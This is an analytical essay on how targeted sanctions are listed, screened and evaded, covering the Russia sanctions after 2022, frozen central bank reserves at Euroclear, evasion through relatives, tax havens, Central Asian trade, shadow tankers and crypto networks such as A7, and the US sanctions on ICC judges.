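On 23 February, for example, the EU listed 351 members of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, for a vote on Ukraine's breakaway regions. This took a single decision based on a published roll-call, and probably few of the 351 had much money in Europe. The United States didn't list Duma members until 24 March, when it listed 328, but it froze VTB's assets six weeks before the EU did, so neither was consistently faster.

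Counts of sanctioned organisations depend partly on whether a government lists subsidiaries by name. Akerman notes that the United States listed Sovcombank together with 22 subsidiaries, so one decision about one bank added 23 names. Even without being listed, any subsidiary of which Sovcombank owned at least half would have been blocked under the 50 Percent Rule. Naming subsidiaries saves banks from having to find them, but it also makes a government appear to have done more than one that doesn't name them.

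The first weeks also produced only a fraction of the eventual list. *Sanctions* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm BCL, put Britain's Russia listings at over 3,400 people, entities and ships in August 2026, including 500 added that year. If these later targets had money in London in February 2022, they had months or years to move it before they were listed.

### How Britain listed more than 370 names in a few hours

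When the war began, Britain's procedure was slower than America's. Its 2018 sanctions law required a minister to have reasonable grounds to suspect a person's involvement, as it still does. At that time, the minister also had to consider the listing appropriate, given the purpose of the sanctions and the likely significant effects on the person.

The Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act of March 2022 removed the second requirement, as the Home Office's *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) set out. Suppose Marta Velden's firm had sold a little fuel to a listed Russian customer. Under the old law, a minister had to ask whether the sale counted as involvement and whether listing her would serve a purpose that justified its effect on her. Under the new standard procedure, the minister has to ask only the first question.

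The urgent procedure, which lets a minister copy an ally's listing in the public interest, requires even less than the standard one. Section 58 of the *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022* lets the minister choose either. A US listing alone is enough, so Britain could list Velden on the judgement of a few American officials, without itself finding that she is involved in anything.

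Ministers tabled these changes on 4 March as amendments to a bill that was mostly about who owns British property. The bill passed all its main stages in the House of Commons on 7 March, finished in the House of Lords on 14 March, and became law on 15 March. A few hours later, the government used the urgent procedure to list many people, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Linklaters' *The UK strengthens its response to money laundering* puts the total at more than 370, including 51 oligarchs and their family members, and says most were listed through the urgent procedure. All of Britain's sanctions programmes together covered just over 2,000 people, entities and ships at about that time.

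"A few hours" measures only the last stage. Officials knew from 4 March what the new law would probably allow, and they could draw up the names while Parliament debated it. An urgent listing made on 15 March would lapse around 10 May, or around 5 July if the minister extended it, unless the minister had by then certified reasonable grounds for suspicion. Officials therefore had up to 112 days to assemble evidence that they would previously have needed before they froze anything.

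### Is this speed worth having?

The main argument for quickly following another country's listing is that a listing in one country warns the target everywhere else. If the United States lists a man on Monday and Britain needs three months to follow, he has three months to empty his London accounts. Britain can lift a mistaken freeze more easily than it can recover money that has left. Some account holders do react quickly. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) includes transfers out of accounts shortly after a listing among the suspected breaches that British firms report.

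This is a good argument for copying an ally's list for a limited time, but it depends on the ally having checked its listings. If American officials confuse two businessmen with similar names, Britain may now freeze the wrong man's money too, without having looked at the evidence. The second listing may look like independent confirmation of the first. Lifting a freeze does not undo all the harm, because a company that cannot pay its staff or its lenders for 112 days may have gone out of business by the time the government admits the mistake.

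The argument also doesn't cover everything in the Act. Once the money is frozen, its owner can no longer move it, so there is much less reason to hurry. Yet Parliament dropped the appropriateness test for ordinary listings as well as urgent ones. It ended the duty to review every listing at least every three years. It also stopped courts from awarding damages for a listing unless the claimant proves bad faith, where negligence used to be enough. This limit applies to any claim begun after 4 March, even one over an earlier listing.

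The government said it cut reviews and reports so that ministers and officials could concentrate on new targets. This saves staff time, but it leaves wrongly listed people to suffer for the mistake. The temporary urgent listing is much easier to defend than these permanent changes, because only the temporary listing stops anyone from moving money.

### What banks did with the new names

The best evidence comes from the FCA, the British regulator, which assessed more than 90 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies, for *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023). Many had "significant backlogs" in assessing, escalating and reporting alerts. Some backlogs lasted a long time because firms had too few staff. Firms that had planned for sanctions on Russia before February 2022 generally coped better.

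The effect of a backlog depends on what a firm does while an alert awaits review. The FCA found that in many cases firms blocked the account or payment as soon as the alert appeared. The listed person then cannot move money through that account, however long the review takes. The delay harms people like Marta Selden, whose name only resembles a listed one. If the firm blocks nothing until the review is done, she can keep using her account, but the listed person has time to withdraw money.

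A backlog can last much longer than the burst of listings that causes it. Suppose a bank normally gets 100 alerts a day and its staff can review 120. New listings push the number to 300 a day for ten working days, so the backlog grows by 180 alerts a day and reaches 1,800. When alerts return to normal, the staff can review only 20 alerts from the backlog each day, so clearing it takes another 90 working days, or more than four months. To clear it in 30 working days, they would need to review 160 alerts a day, a third more than before.

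The FCA does not give the size of any backlog or its length in days, so nobody can check a calculation like this against what happened in 2022. The firms also weren't a random sample, because the FCA chose some of them on the basis of specific intelligence or reports. Its findings therefore probably make the average firm look somewhat worse than it was.

Even a firm with no backlog of alerts could catch a listed customer late or miss one entirely. Some firms did not monitor how quickly they loaded new lists, and some could not raise an alert for certain names on the British list.

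By May 2026, the FCA had assessed more than 150 firms. Of those it examined proactively, about two-thirds loaded a new list within a day of notification, and 76 percent screened names daily. About 44 percent of firms said they closed name alerts within one working day on average, but over a quarter took three to five days. If these three practices were unrelated, only about 22 percent of firms would do all of them, and if every firm that closed alerts within a day also did the other two, the share would be about 44 percent. So even four years after the invasion, probably fewer than half of these firms could reliably load a new name, check it and settle the alert within about three days.

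The FCA also tested the software with names from the British list. When the names matched exactly, 90 percent of the alerts identified the right person or organisation, compared with 75 percent when the spelling differed slightly. These percentages do not measure how many listed names produced no alert.

Even a correct match does not guarantee a freeze. The FCA reports that staff at one retail bank identified a customer as subject to an asset freeze but did not know how to restrict the account and only put a marker on it. A card payment and an internal transfer still went through. In September 2025, OFSI published a notice about Vanquis Bank because the bank had left a listed person's account open for eight days, during which the customer withdrew money and made a purchase.

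Most firms, however, have never had a listed customer whose assets they could freeze. Among firms that reported repeat screening to the FCA for 2024–25, 95 percent had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among the payments they screened. Some may have missed one, as Starling did, but most probably had none to find, because wealthy Russians had used a small number of banks, brokers and wealth managers. Thousands of institutions still had to search so that a listed person could not simply move to another firm.

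### The central bank's reserves

A country's central bank keeps foreign reserves, mostly bonds and deposits in other currencies, to pay for imports and support its own currency. Russia had about $640 billion in reserves in February 2022, and the allied restrictions covered roughly half of them.

On Monday 28 February, OFAC prohibited US persons from dealing with Russia's central bank and its National Wealth Fund, as Akerman reports. The EU banned transactions involving the central bank's reserves on the same day. The governments had announced their plan on the evening of Saturday 26 February, when markets were closed, so Russia had some warning but little opportunity to sell anything before the bans were in place.

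These bans on dealing with one named institution needed almost no screening. A central bank holds its reserves at other central banks and a few large custodians, which know exactly whose they are and don't need name matching to find them. Each can carry out the ban by refusing instructions from that one client.

The most important custodian in Europe was Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) cites Euroclear's results of 30 October 2026, which showed that it held €204 billion of Russian state assets. The EU total was about €210 billion in November, according to Report's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026), an Azerbaijani news item that relied on Russian media for the Commission's remarks. If both figures are right, Euroclear held about 97 percent of the Russian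 state assets immobilised in the EU.

Russia still owns these assets, but it cannot use them. When a bond Russia holds at Euroclear matures, Euroclear has to keep the cash, which it invests. The investments earned €3.6 billion in the first part of 2026. Most of the income goes to a levy that the EU uses to support Ukraine, and Euroclear had paid €8 billion under the levy by August 2026. Euroclear also reported €233 million in direct costs from Russian sanctions and countermeasures, mostly money set aside for claims in Russian courts.

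The decision to immobilise the assets took days in 2022, and in December 2025 the EU decided to keep them immobilised indefinitely. The Commission has tied the assets to loans for Ukraine and expects to use their income to cover repayments of about €140 billion. At €3–4 billion a year, that would take 35 to 47 years.

### How much is frozen?

In June 2022 the allied governments said they had blocked more than $30 billion belonging to listed Russians and immobilised about $300 billion of Russian central bank assets. By that count, the bans on dealing with the central bank froze about ten times as much money as the listings of people and companies.

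More recent figures cover different places and use different methods, so adding them together would be a mistake.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Assets frozen under Britain's Russia sanctions, at current value | £22.5 billion | 2024 review |
| Assets frozen under Britain's Russia sanctions since February 2022, at their value when frozen | £28.7 billion | May 2025 |
| Russian state assets at Euroclear | €204 billion | October 2026 |
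| Russian state assets immobilised in the EU, including those at Euroclear | About €210 billion | November 2026 |

The two British figures come from the same OFSI annual review. The smaller one is the value of listed people's property on a set date each year, as reported by everyone required to do so because they hold such property. The larger one is a running total of what assets were worth when firms froze them, and OFSI does not adjust it when share prices fall, when it licenses a payment or when the government removes someone from the list. OFSI warns that neither gives a complete picture. Both include assets abroad that are subject to British sanctions, and OFSI doesn't separate private wealth from the property of state-owned companies. They are therefore a poor measure of how much oligarchs lost access to.

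The smaller figure more than doubled in a year, from £10.2 billion to £22.5 billion. Most of the increase probably came from better reporting or changes in value rather than new listings. Britain added only 191 names to its Russia list in 2024–25, about 10 percent more than before, and the running total rose by less than £4 billion. OFSI says that Russia's attempts to move assets out of its central securities depository complicated the reporting.

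British ministers usually quote the larger figure. Livermore (2026), a Treasury minister, repeated it in March 2026 in *Freezing of Assets* when asked how much of the money had gone to Ukraine. The question also covered £2.5 billion from Roman Abramovich's 2022 sale of Chelsea Football Club, money he had promised to a humanitarian cause. The next annual British figure will use values from 30 September 2026, which firms had to submit by 30 November, according to OFSI's notice in Mr. Sanctions' *September 30, 2026* (2026).

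The European figures in the table exclude private assets. They are also much larger than the British figures, but this has little to do with the quality of enforcement, since Russia's central bank happened to keep a large part of its reserves at a company in Brussels.

### How soon did Russia feel it?

The first economic effects came almost immediately. On Monday 28 February the rouble lost nearly a third of its value at one point, and Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 percent to 20 percent. The most likely cause is the immobilisation of the reserves, which took away much of the foreign money the central bank could have used to buy roubles.

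By late April the rouble was back at its pre-invasion level. Russia had restricted purchases of foreign currency and made exporters convert most of their earnings into roubles, while oil and gas money kept coming in and imports collapsed. The strong rouble partly reflected how little Russians could buy abroad, so its recovery doesn't show that the sanctions had stopped working.

The effect of the individual listings on Russia's economy is much harder to determine. Governments restricted the reserves, banks and exports within days of each other, and hundreds of foreign companies left the country although no law required them to. The exchange rate reflected all of these causes together. The effect on a listed person is easier to observe, because it begins when her bank refuses a payment, but the frozen-asset totals do not show how she lived afterwards or which assets she had moved before she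 was listed.

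## How do listed people and states get around screening?

Screening software looks for a listed name, or for a company that the bank knows a listed person owns. It misses assets that someone else holds, assets whose owner nobody can identify, and companies in which listed owners together hold less than half. An institution that doesn't screen, or that screens only against another government's list, can miss even a listed name. Some of these gaps are harder to use than others. A billionaire can transfer shares to his wife in a day, but building an alternative payment network takes a government.

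### Share transfers in early 2022

On the day the EU listed the steel billionaire Alexei Mordashov, he moved control of a stake worth about $1.1 billion in the mining company Nordgold to his wife, NDTV reported. According to the journalist Mark Hollingsworth, Aleksandra Melnichenko, the wife of the fertiliser billionaire Andrey Melnichenko, became the beneficiary of the trust behind his company EuroChem the day before the EU listed him. The Swiss agency that oversees sanctions accepted that she was the owner, and banks unblocked EuroChem's accounts.

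The EU listed Aleksandra Melnichenko as well in June 2022. A 2021 executive order also lets American officials list the spouses and adult children of listed Russians, as Financial Advisor notes. A transfer to a spouse may therefore gain only a few months, though that is much longer than the hours or days a bank needs to load a new name.

In March 2022, according to the sanctions-data company Kharon, two listed shareholders in Alfa-Bank's parent company transferred their shares to a colleague, Andrei Kosogov, raising his stake from 3.9 percent to about 41 percent. Media reports valued the transfers from listed owners at more than $4 billion. Two other listed owners, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, kept 32 and 12.4 percent. Their combined 44.4 percent was below the threshold of the 50 Percent Rule, which applies to the total held by listed owners. A bank therefore could not treat the parent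 company as blocked on ownership alone, although the United States blocked Alfa-Bank itself by name in April.

A transfer like this is evasion only if the seller secretly keeps control, and a share register doesn't show whether they do. Sometimes OFAC wants listed people to sell. After it listed the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska in 2018, officials asked for his stake in the company En+ to fall below the threshold. He cut it from 70 to 45 percent, and OFAC took the company off its list.

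Company records give some idea of how much property listed people could move. In *Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques*, Nicolazzo and Anastasio (2024) matched the EU and OFAC lists against these records. They found 342 listed people and organisations with links to 9,866 European companies in December 2021, shortly before the invasion. A listed party held shares directly in only 272 of these companies. In 1,871 of them, or more than five for each listed party, the stakes exceeded 50 percent at every step in the chain of ownership, so sanctions would reach the company even if it was not listed itself.

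Nicolazzo and Anastasio also compared ownership in December 2021 and September 2022 in eight cases. In five, most involving businessmen with companies in Cyprus or Britain, the new structure was more complicated than a simple sale and often hid the final owner. In the other three, politicians handed their companies to relatives or associates. One restructuring took place in December 2021 and one family transfer in January 2022, before the invasion. The researchers picked these cases because the changes looked relevant, so the sample can't show how common such changes were. They also left out the longest ownership chains, which were too hard to reconstruct.

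### Deposits in tax havens

*Bypassing Sanctions* (Langenmayr, Tovmasyan and Vosseler, 2025) provides a broader measure, based on the deposits from abroad reported by banks in 30 countries, ten of them tax havens. It compares deposits from countries under US or EU financial sanctions with deposits from other countries, before and after the sanctions began. Its main data cover 1996 to 2015. If haven deposits from a sanctioned country grew by 24 percent while those from other countries grew by 5 percent, the estimated effect of the sanctions would be an increase of about 18 percent (1.24/1.05).

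One study found that haven deposits rose by 18 percent after American sanctions on individuals, with most of the increase in the first few quarters. After broad American sanctions on a whole economy, they fell by about 30 percent, probably because people brought their money home. Money held at home is harder to use abroad, but Western governments can't freeze it.

These figures cover everyone in a country and do not separate listed people from the rest. Some of the increase probably came from people who feared being listed next. On the other hand, if a Russian keeps money in Switzerland through a Cypriot company, it is counted as Cypriot. The statistics also leave out shares and bonds, which make up about three-quarters of offshore wealth. The real movement could easily be larger than 18 percent.

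*Sanction-busting through tax havens*, by Kavakli and colleagues, similarly found that targets' funds fell in the sanctioning countries and rose in the havens. Langenmayr and colleagues estimated that rise at 31 percent. They also searched the Panama Papers, a large leak of offshore company records, for people on the American list. They found only a few, but most of these people, or their relatives and associates, had set up their offshore companies years before the listing. They had probably set them up for other reasons, such as avoiding tax, but the companies were already in place when they needed them.

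CSD (2026), a policy brief, describes how Russian owners who had used holding companies in Cyprus, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to save tax began using them after 2022 to withstand sanctions.

It is less clear whether forcing companies to reveal their owners would help. *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford accounting professor Jinhwan Kim and his co-authors, who traced 71 companies under oligarchs' control to about 1,800 affiliates in 100 countries. The share of affiliates in tax havens rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 30 percent in 2023. Sanctioned firms in EU countries with disclosure rules increased their number of tax-haven subsidiaries by 55 to 200 percent, compared with sanctioned firms not subject to them. Kim concludes that disclosure fails if only some countries require it.

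However, part of the rise since 2009 must have other causes, because the first large sanctions on Russia came in 2014. A company that keeps operating doesn't necessarily pay its listed owner anything.

*The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found a more encouraging effect in British property. In 2022 Britain announced that offshore companies owning property there would have to name their real owners in a public register. Purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies, even when the researchers left out the havens that Russians favoured. The two results are compatible because a holding company can move from Cyprus to the Seychelles, while a house in London remains subject to British law.

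### Trade through Russia's neighbours

The most careful measurement of evasion concerns lists of banned goods. In 2022 the EU banned exports of many products to Russia. Customs officers check the destination the exporter declares, much as a bank checks the name on a payment. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, looked for goods that reached Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are in a customs union with it.

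A simple rise in exports to Kazakhstan would prove little, because Kazakhstan might just be buying more of everything. They therefore made three comparisons at once, using monthly exports from the EU and Britain between 2017 and 2022. In simplified form, they estimated

effect = (S_d − N_d) − (S_w − N_w)

where S is the change in exports of sanctioned goods after the sanctions began and N is the change for other goods. The subscript d stands for the destination being studied and w for the rest of the world. Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by about 80 percent more than other goods did. Exports of the same goods to the three neighbours rose by about 30 percent more. Before March 2022, the two groups of goods had followed similar trends.

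The three neighbours bought $4.3 billion more of the sanctioned goods between March and December 2022, a figure that includes American exports. This rerouted trade was worth less than 10 percent of the fall in direct sales to Russia, but the percentage varied widely between products.

| Exports from the EU and Britain, 2022 | Fall in direct exports to Russia | Rise in exports to the three neighbours | Share replaced |
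|---|---|---|---|
| One class of petrol cars | $424 million | About $266 million | About 63% |
| Computers | $49 million | $115 million | About 235% |

For more than 230 product codes, the neighbours' extra purchases replaced over half of what Russia had lost. The 10 percent average has little bearing on whether an army can get the particular chip it is short of.

Some of the goods apparently never reached the neighbours. In the five years before the war, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded about as many imports from Europe as Europe recorded exports to them. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by about 50 percentage points for sanctioned goods, and $0.8 billion of trade went missing. For one group of engine parts, the ratio fell from 95 percent to 17 percent. The goods were most likely unloaded in Russia on the way. In a later version of the study that extends to 2023,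 Chupilkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that around half of the additional exports to the three countries went missing.

The 10 percent figure understates how much Russia could replace, because it excludes sales from China and Turkey, whose exports to Russia began to rise above trend from about the middle of 2022. The figure may also overstate evasion a little, since the product codes are broad and cover some goods that anyone could legally sell. Rerouting also cost Russia money, as Chupilkin and colleagues found a substantial rise in the unit value of the goods it received, directly or indirectly.

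Goods were still reaching Russia through Central Asia in 2025. Flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia grew that year, according to a report summarised by bne IntelliNews. High-priority goods include electronic components and machine tools.

### Tankers outside Western services

From December 2022, the G7 countries and the EU forbade their companies to ship, insure or finance Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. The measure depended on Western insurers, which covered most of the world's tankers. Russia and its trading partners then assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers, often owned by obscure companies, that did not use these insurers. Babina and colleagues (2023, cited in Chupilkin and colleagues) found that Russia largely redirected its oil to other markets. India bought very little Russian crude before the war, but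 by 2024 Russia supplied more than a third of its crude imports.

A tanker should be easier to screen than a person. Its International Maritime Organization identification number stays the same when its name, flag or owner changes, so a port only needs to look for an exact match to that number. In January 2025 OFAC listed 183 ships in one day, most of them tankers. By the end of that year, the EU had barred nearly 600 ships from its ports and European services.

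The effect of a listing then depends on whether ports and buyers outside the West respect it. Many Indian refiners and some Chinese ports refused ships on the American list, and a number of those ships sat idle for months. A ship that only the EU has listed probably has fewer problems in Asia because, as Langenmayr and colleagues point out, the EU has not used secondary sanctions. Ports can identify the ship in either case, but admitting one on the American list can expose them to such sanctions.

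### Payments outside the dollar

Russia and China now settle most of their trade in yuan and roubles, which keeps the payments out of New York. But large Chinese banks still have dollar business to lose, as Marta Velden's bank in Singapore does. After an American order of December 2023 threatened foreign banks that served Russia's military suppliers, many Chinese banks delayed or returned Russian payments. *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the growing use of cryptocurrency in Russian military procurement to the loss of dollar and euro channels and the nervousness of banks in friendly countries.

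The largest known alternative is A7, a payment network. Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman convicted of fraud, founded it in 2024 with Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank. Both founders were already under American sanctions. A7 works through companies that Washington calls sub-agents, which make payments for listed parties look like ordinary commerce. Iran has used the same companies, according to *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), an American announcement of 1 October.

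A7 claimed in January 2026 that it had handled payments worth $91.5 billion, or about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) traced more than $17 billion to the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 has a commercial reason to exaggerate, and FinCEN can count only what it has found, so the true volume is probably between the two figures.

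Some of this money went through banks that screen carefully. Zaikova, in *The US imposes sanctions on Russian financial network A7*, cites a *Financial Times* investigation that traced more than $6.9 billion, involving at least 200 shell companies, through international banks such as Citigroup and Standard Chartered. Better name matching or more frequent rescreening would not have stopped these payments, because the companies named in them were presumably not on any list the banks used.

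The United States listed several A7 companies in August 2025. In October 2026 it listed the whole network as a transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed a ban on transfers involving the sub-agents. Officials must still identify each sub-agent before a bank can refuse it, and investigating a company usually takes longer than registering a new one.

### Freezing a token without a bank

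A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The largest is USDT, issued by the company Tether. Anyone can hold USDT at an address, which is a string of characters on a public ledger, and send it without a bank. This appeals to people whom banks refuse. But Tether controls the program that records the balances, and it can bar any address from sending USDT. In March 2025, Tether worked with the US Secret Service to freeze $23 million linked to the Russian exchange Garantex, according to CVJ.CH's *A7A5*.

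Freezing this kind of asset takes even fewer people than a bank listing does. If Velden held USDT, a few employees of one company could freeze it everywhere at once, with no risk of confusing her address with Marta Selden's. But someone must first establish that the address is hers. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026) explains that this remains the difficult part, especially when the owner holds the keys herself and moves funds between ledgers.

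Tether can freeze an address quickly but not instantly, because several of its key-holders have to approve each freeze. The compliance company AMLBot reported in May 2025 that in one case about 44 minutes passed between the first approval and the freeze. It estimated that owners of targeted addresses had moved about $78 million out of reach during such gaps since 2017. Before the first approval, investigators have to trace the address and Tether has to act on their request, which can take much longer.

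So far Tether has cooperated partly by choice. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, will make cooperation a condition of access to the American market. It takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. American stablecoin issuers will have to be technically able to freeze tokens, obey lawful orders to do so, and run an effective sanctions compliance programme, which no specific regulation requires of banks. Exchanges will be allowed to offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin to Americans only if the issuer can and does carry out American orders.

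The Act does not address tokens that have no issuer, such as bitcoin. It also gives authorities little power over an issuer that works for the people on the list.

### Garantex, Grinex and A7A5

The United States and Britain listed the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in 2022, but the EU did not follow until February 2025. Garantex kept operating for nearly three years after the American listing. In March 2025 American and European authorities seized its servers, and a new exchange in Kyrgyzstan, Grinex, took over much of its business.

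Global Ledger's *Sanctions Cut Grinex Volumes by ~60%, but the Platform Continues Operating* tracked Grinex's transactions on the public ledger before and after the United States listed it on 14 August 2025. From 6 March until the listing, Grinex handled about $1.33 billion in USDT a month, counting money in both directions, and about half of this moved through large international exchanges. Over the next three months, its volume fell to about half a billion dollars a month. Many of its partners evidently heeded the listing, but enough others kept trading with Grinex for it to stay in business.

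Grinex was also the main market for A7A5, a rouble stablecoin that belongs to the A7 network. A Kyrgyz company issues it, and rouble deposits at Promsvyazbank back it. Neither the company nor the bank has any reason to freeze a balance at OFAC's request. A7A5 is vulnerable when holders exchange it for something a foreign supplier will accept, usually USDT, because they then depend on exchanges and counterparties that its backers do not control.

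In April 2026 Grinex closed after its customers lost about $15 million in assets. It blamed an attack by a foreign state, though others suspected its own operators. Realtid's *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* reports two accounts of the aftermath. Elliptic, a British company that analyses blockchain data, said that trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96 percent and that the issuer had stopped creating new tokens. The head of Promsvyazbank said that turnover since the launch had reached nearly $140 billion.

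Both could be right, because a running total never falls, even if trading stops. Smart, Curtis and Gorbach (2026), in *What the A7A5 stablecoin did after Grinex collapsed*, found that 99 percent of the token's $470 million supply had moved into four wallets. This looks much more like insiders holding tokens or moving them among themselves than like traders using a currency. It is hard to know how much of this sanctions caused, since the theft was the immediate cause of Grinex's closure. But a listed exchange has trouble finding partners and repairing its reputation, which may be why no equally open market replaced Grinex.

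Overall figures for crypto evasion need similar care, because the total grows when governments list a big network, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Sanctioned entities received 694 percent more cryptocurrency in 2025 than the year before, according to the analysis company Chainalysis (summarised in Garcia, 2026, *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*). PISM notes that the 2025 volumes were high partly because A7 had come under sanctions and analysts had identified more of its addresses.

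The totals can be too low for the same reason. Addresses linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps received more than $3 billion in 2025, up from $2 billion in 2024, according to Asia Times. That excludes two exchanges that OFAC did not list until January 2026. Another Iran-linked network, Shelbit, had handled more than $4 billion since May 2024 by the time it came under sanctions in 2026, according to Reuters reporting cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

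### Governments that forbid compliance

Some governments order their companies not to follow another country's list. The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996 and updated in 2018, forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if obeying the statute would seriously harm it. It can also sue in Europe to recover losses caused by the American measures.

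The statute did little to keep European business in Iran after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018. Large companies left, and SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, disconnected a number of Iranian banks that November. When Deutsche Telekom ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli, the bank sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. A German court could still consider whether keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate losses.

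Even under a strict reading of the EU blocking statute, a bank must weigh a fine in Europe against the loss of its dollar accounts. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany tried to spare banks this choice by creating INSTEX, a company to settle trade with Iran without moving dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

Brazil had a more sympathetic target to protect. On 30 July 2025 OFAC listed Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice overseeing the criminal case against former president Jair Bolsonaro. On 18 August another justice, Flávio Dino, ruled in a separate case that foreign laws and orders have no automatic effect in Brazil and that banks there need the Supreme Court's approval to act on them. Shares in the largest Brazilian banks fell sharply the next day because investors saw that the banks might have to break either Brazilian or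 American rules.

The protection worked mostly inside Brazil. Moraes continued to work as a judge and warned that Brazilian courts could punish banks that blocked domestic assets on American orders. But no Brazilian court could make an American card company serve him. Brazilian newspapers reported that one bank cancelled his American-branded card and offered him one from Elo, a domestic network. In September, shortly after the court convicted Bolsonaro, OFAC also listed Moraes's wife and a family company. It removed all three names on 12 December 2025, after relations between the two governments improved.

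Moraes never had to evade screening, because he could rely on Brazil's own currency, a domestic card network and his colleagues on the country's highest court. He still lost some ordinary services for four and a half months.

### Who can escape?

States have the most ways to get around screening. Russia could sell its oil to other buyers, import goods through its neighbours, use a state bank to back a digital token and make its own banks ignore foreign lists. These measures were expensive and did not recover the reserves held at Euroclear or most of the lost European trade. But they kept the country supplied, and the government could spread the cost over 140 million people.

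Very rich people can use many of the same gaps on a smaller scale. They have relatives and partners who can hold shares, lawyers in several countries, and often offshore companies set up years earlier. They may still lose a lot, because whoever holds the shares may refuse to give them back, and officials may list the relatives too.

Velden is less able to get around screening, because both her accounts are in her own name and she had no warning. She might persuade a friend to hold her future earnings, but that would not release the money already frozen.

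A salaried employee has hardly any of these options. Her wages and rent go through the same account at her only bank, so a single match there is enough to block both. She owns no company whose shares she could transfer. A stablecoin might let her receive money from a stranger, but her landlord and the electricity company probably won't accept it. If her government made or supports the listing, no court at home will order the bank to serve her.

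## What happens when the target is an individual who cannot move abroad or hide assets?

Judges of the International Criminal Court live in or near The Hague, draw a salary and have to attend hearings. They cannot turn to other buyers, as a sanctioned oil exporter can by selling to India, and most have no company to put in a spouse's name. Most of the people who blocked central Ottawa with trucks in early 2022 were similarly limited. Individuals like these can be listed by a foreign government or by their own. The United States put the judges on its SDN List, and Canadian police gave the names of some protesters to their banks.

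### From one prosecutor to the whole court

Executive Order 14203, which declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court in February 2025, has the Secretary of State choose whom to list, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General. According to The Hill, one ground for listing is that a foreigner has "directly engaged" in an effort by the court to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute a protected person without the consent of that person's country. Protected persons include Americans and Israelis. A judge can therefore meet the test by doing her ordinary work on a case against one of them.

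| Date | Added to the SDN List under the order | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor | 1 |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | 5 |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a United Nations human rights expert | 6 |
| 20 August 2025 | Two judges and two deputy prosecutors | 10 |
| 4 September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights organisations | 13 |
| 18 December 2025 | Two judges | 15 |
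| 18 August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer | 17 |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself | 18 |

Published counts of those sanctioned differ because they cover different groups. The State Department's fact sheet of October 2026, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), gives 17 "persons" before the listing of the court. That total includes the three Palestinian groups, because a legal "person" can be an organisation. Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026) mistakenly reports "seventeen individuals", when there were 14. The Associated Press, cited in Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), counts 13 current and former court staff, which leaves out Albanese and the organisations. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICC's 'deep concern' at fresh US sanctions* (2026) counts only the judges listed up to early August,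 of whom there were eight. Akane's listing raised the number of judges to nine. The court has 18 judges.

The December listings show how little preparation a listing can need. On 15 December 2025 the court's appeals judges ruled against Israel. Three days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed two of them, Gocha Lordkipanidze of Georgia and Erdenebalsuren Damdin of Mongolia. Human Rights Voices' *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (2025) reproduces his statement, which cites their votes with the majority. Officials could establish those votes from the court's published rulings, without informants or bank records. The remaining judges could also see which vote had led to the listings.

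OFAC then published the names in the usual way. Akane's entry in OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026) gives her date and place of birth, her nationality, and the number and expiry date of her Japanese passport. With these details, a bank is unlikely to confuse her with another Tomoko Akane. False positives are much less of a problem for an official who wants to target a particular judge than for people like Marta Selden.

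### What closed, and who closed it

Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge listed in June 2025, told the European Parliament that companies had blocked or cancelled her Apple, iCloud, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight and without warning. The Estonian public broadcaster ERR reports her testimony in *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*, its summary of an article in The Times. In the same article, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, who helped approve the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, compares his life to being sent back to the 1990s. Lordkipanidze says he cannot send money to Georgia to pay a relative's carer.

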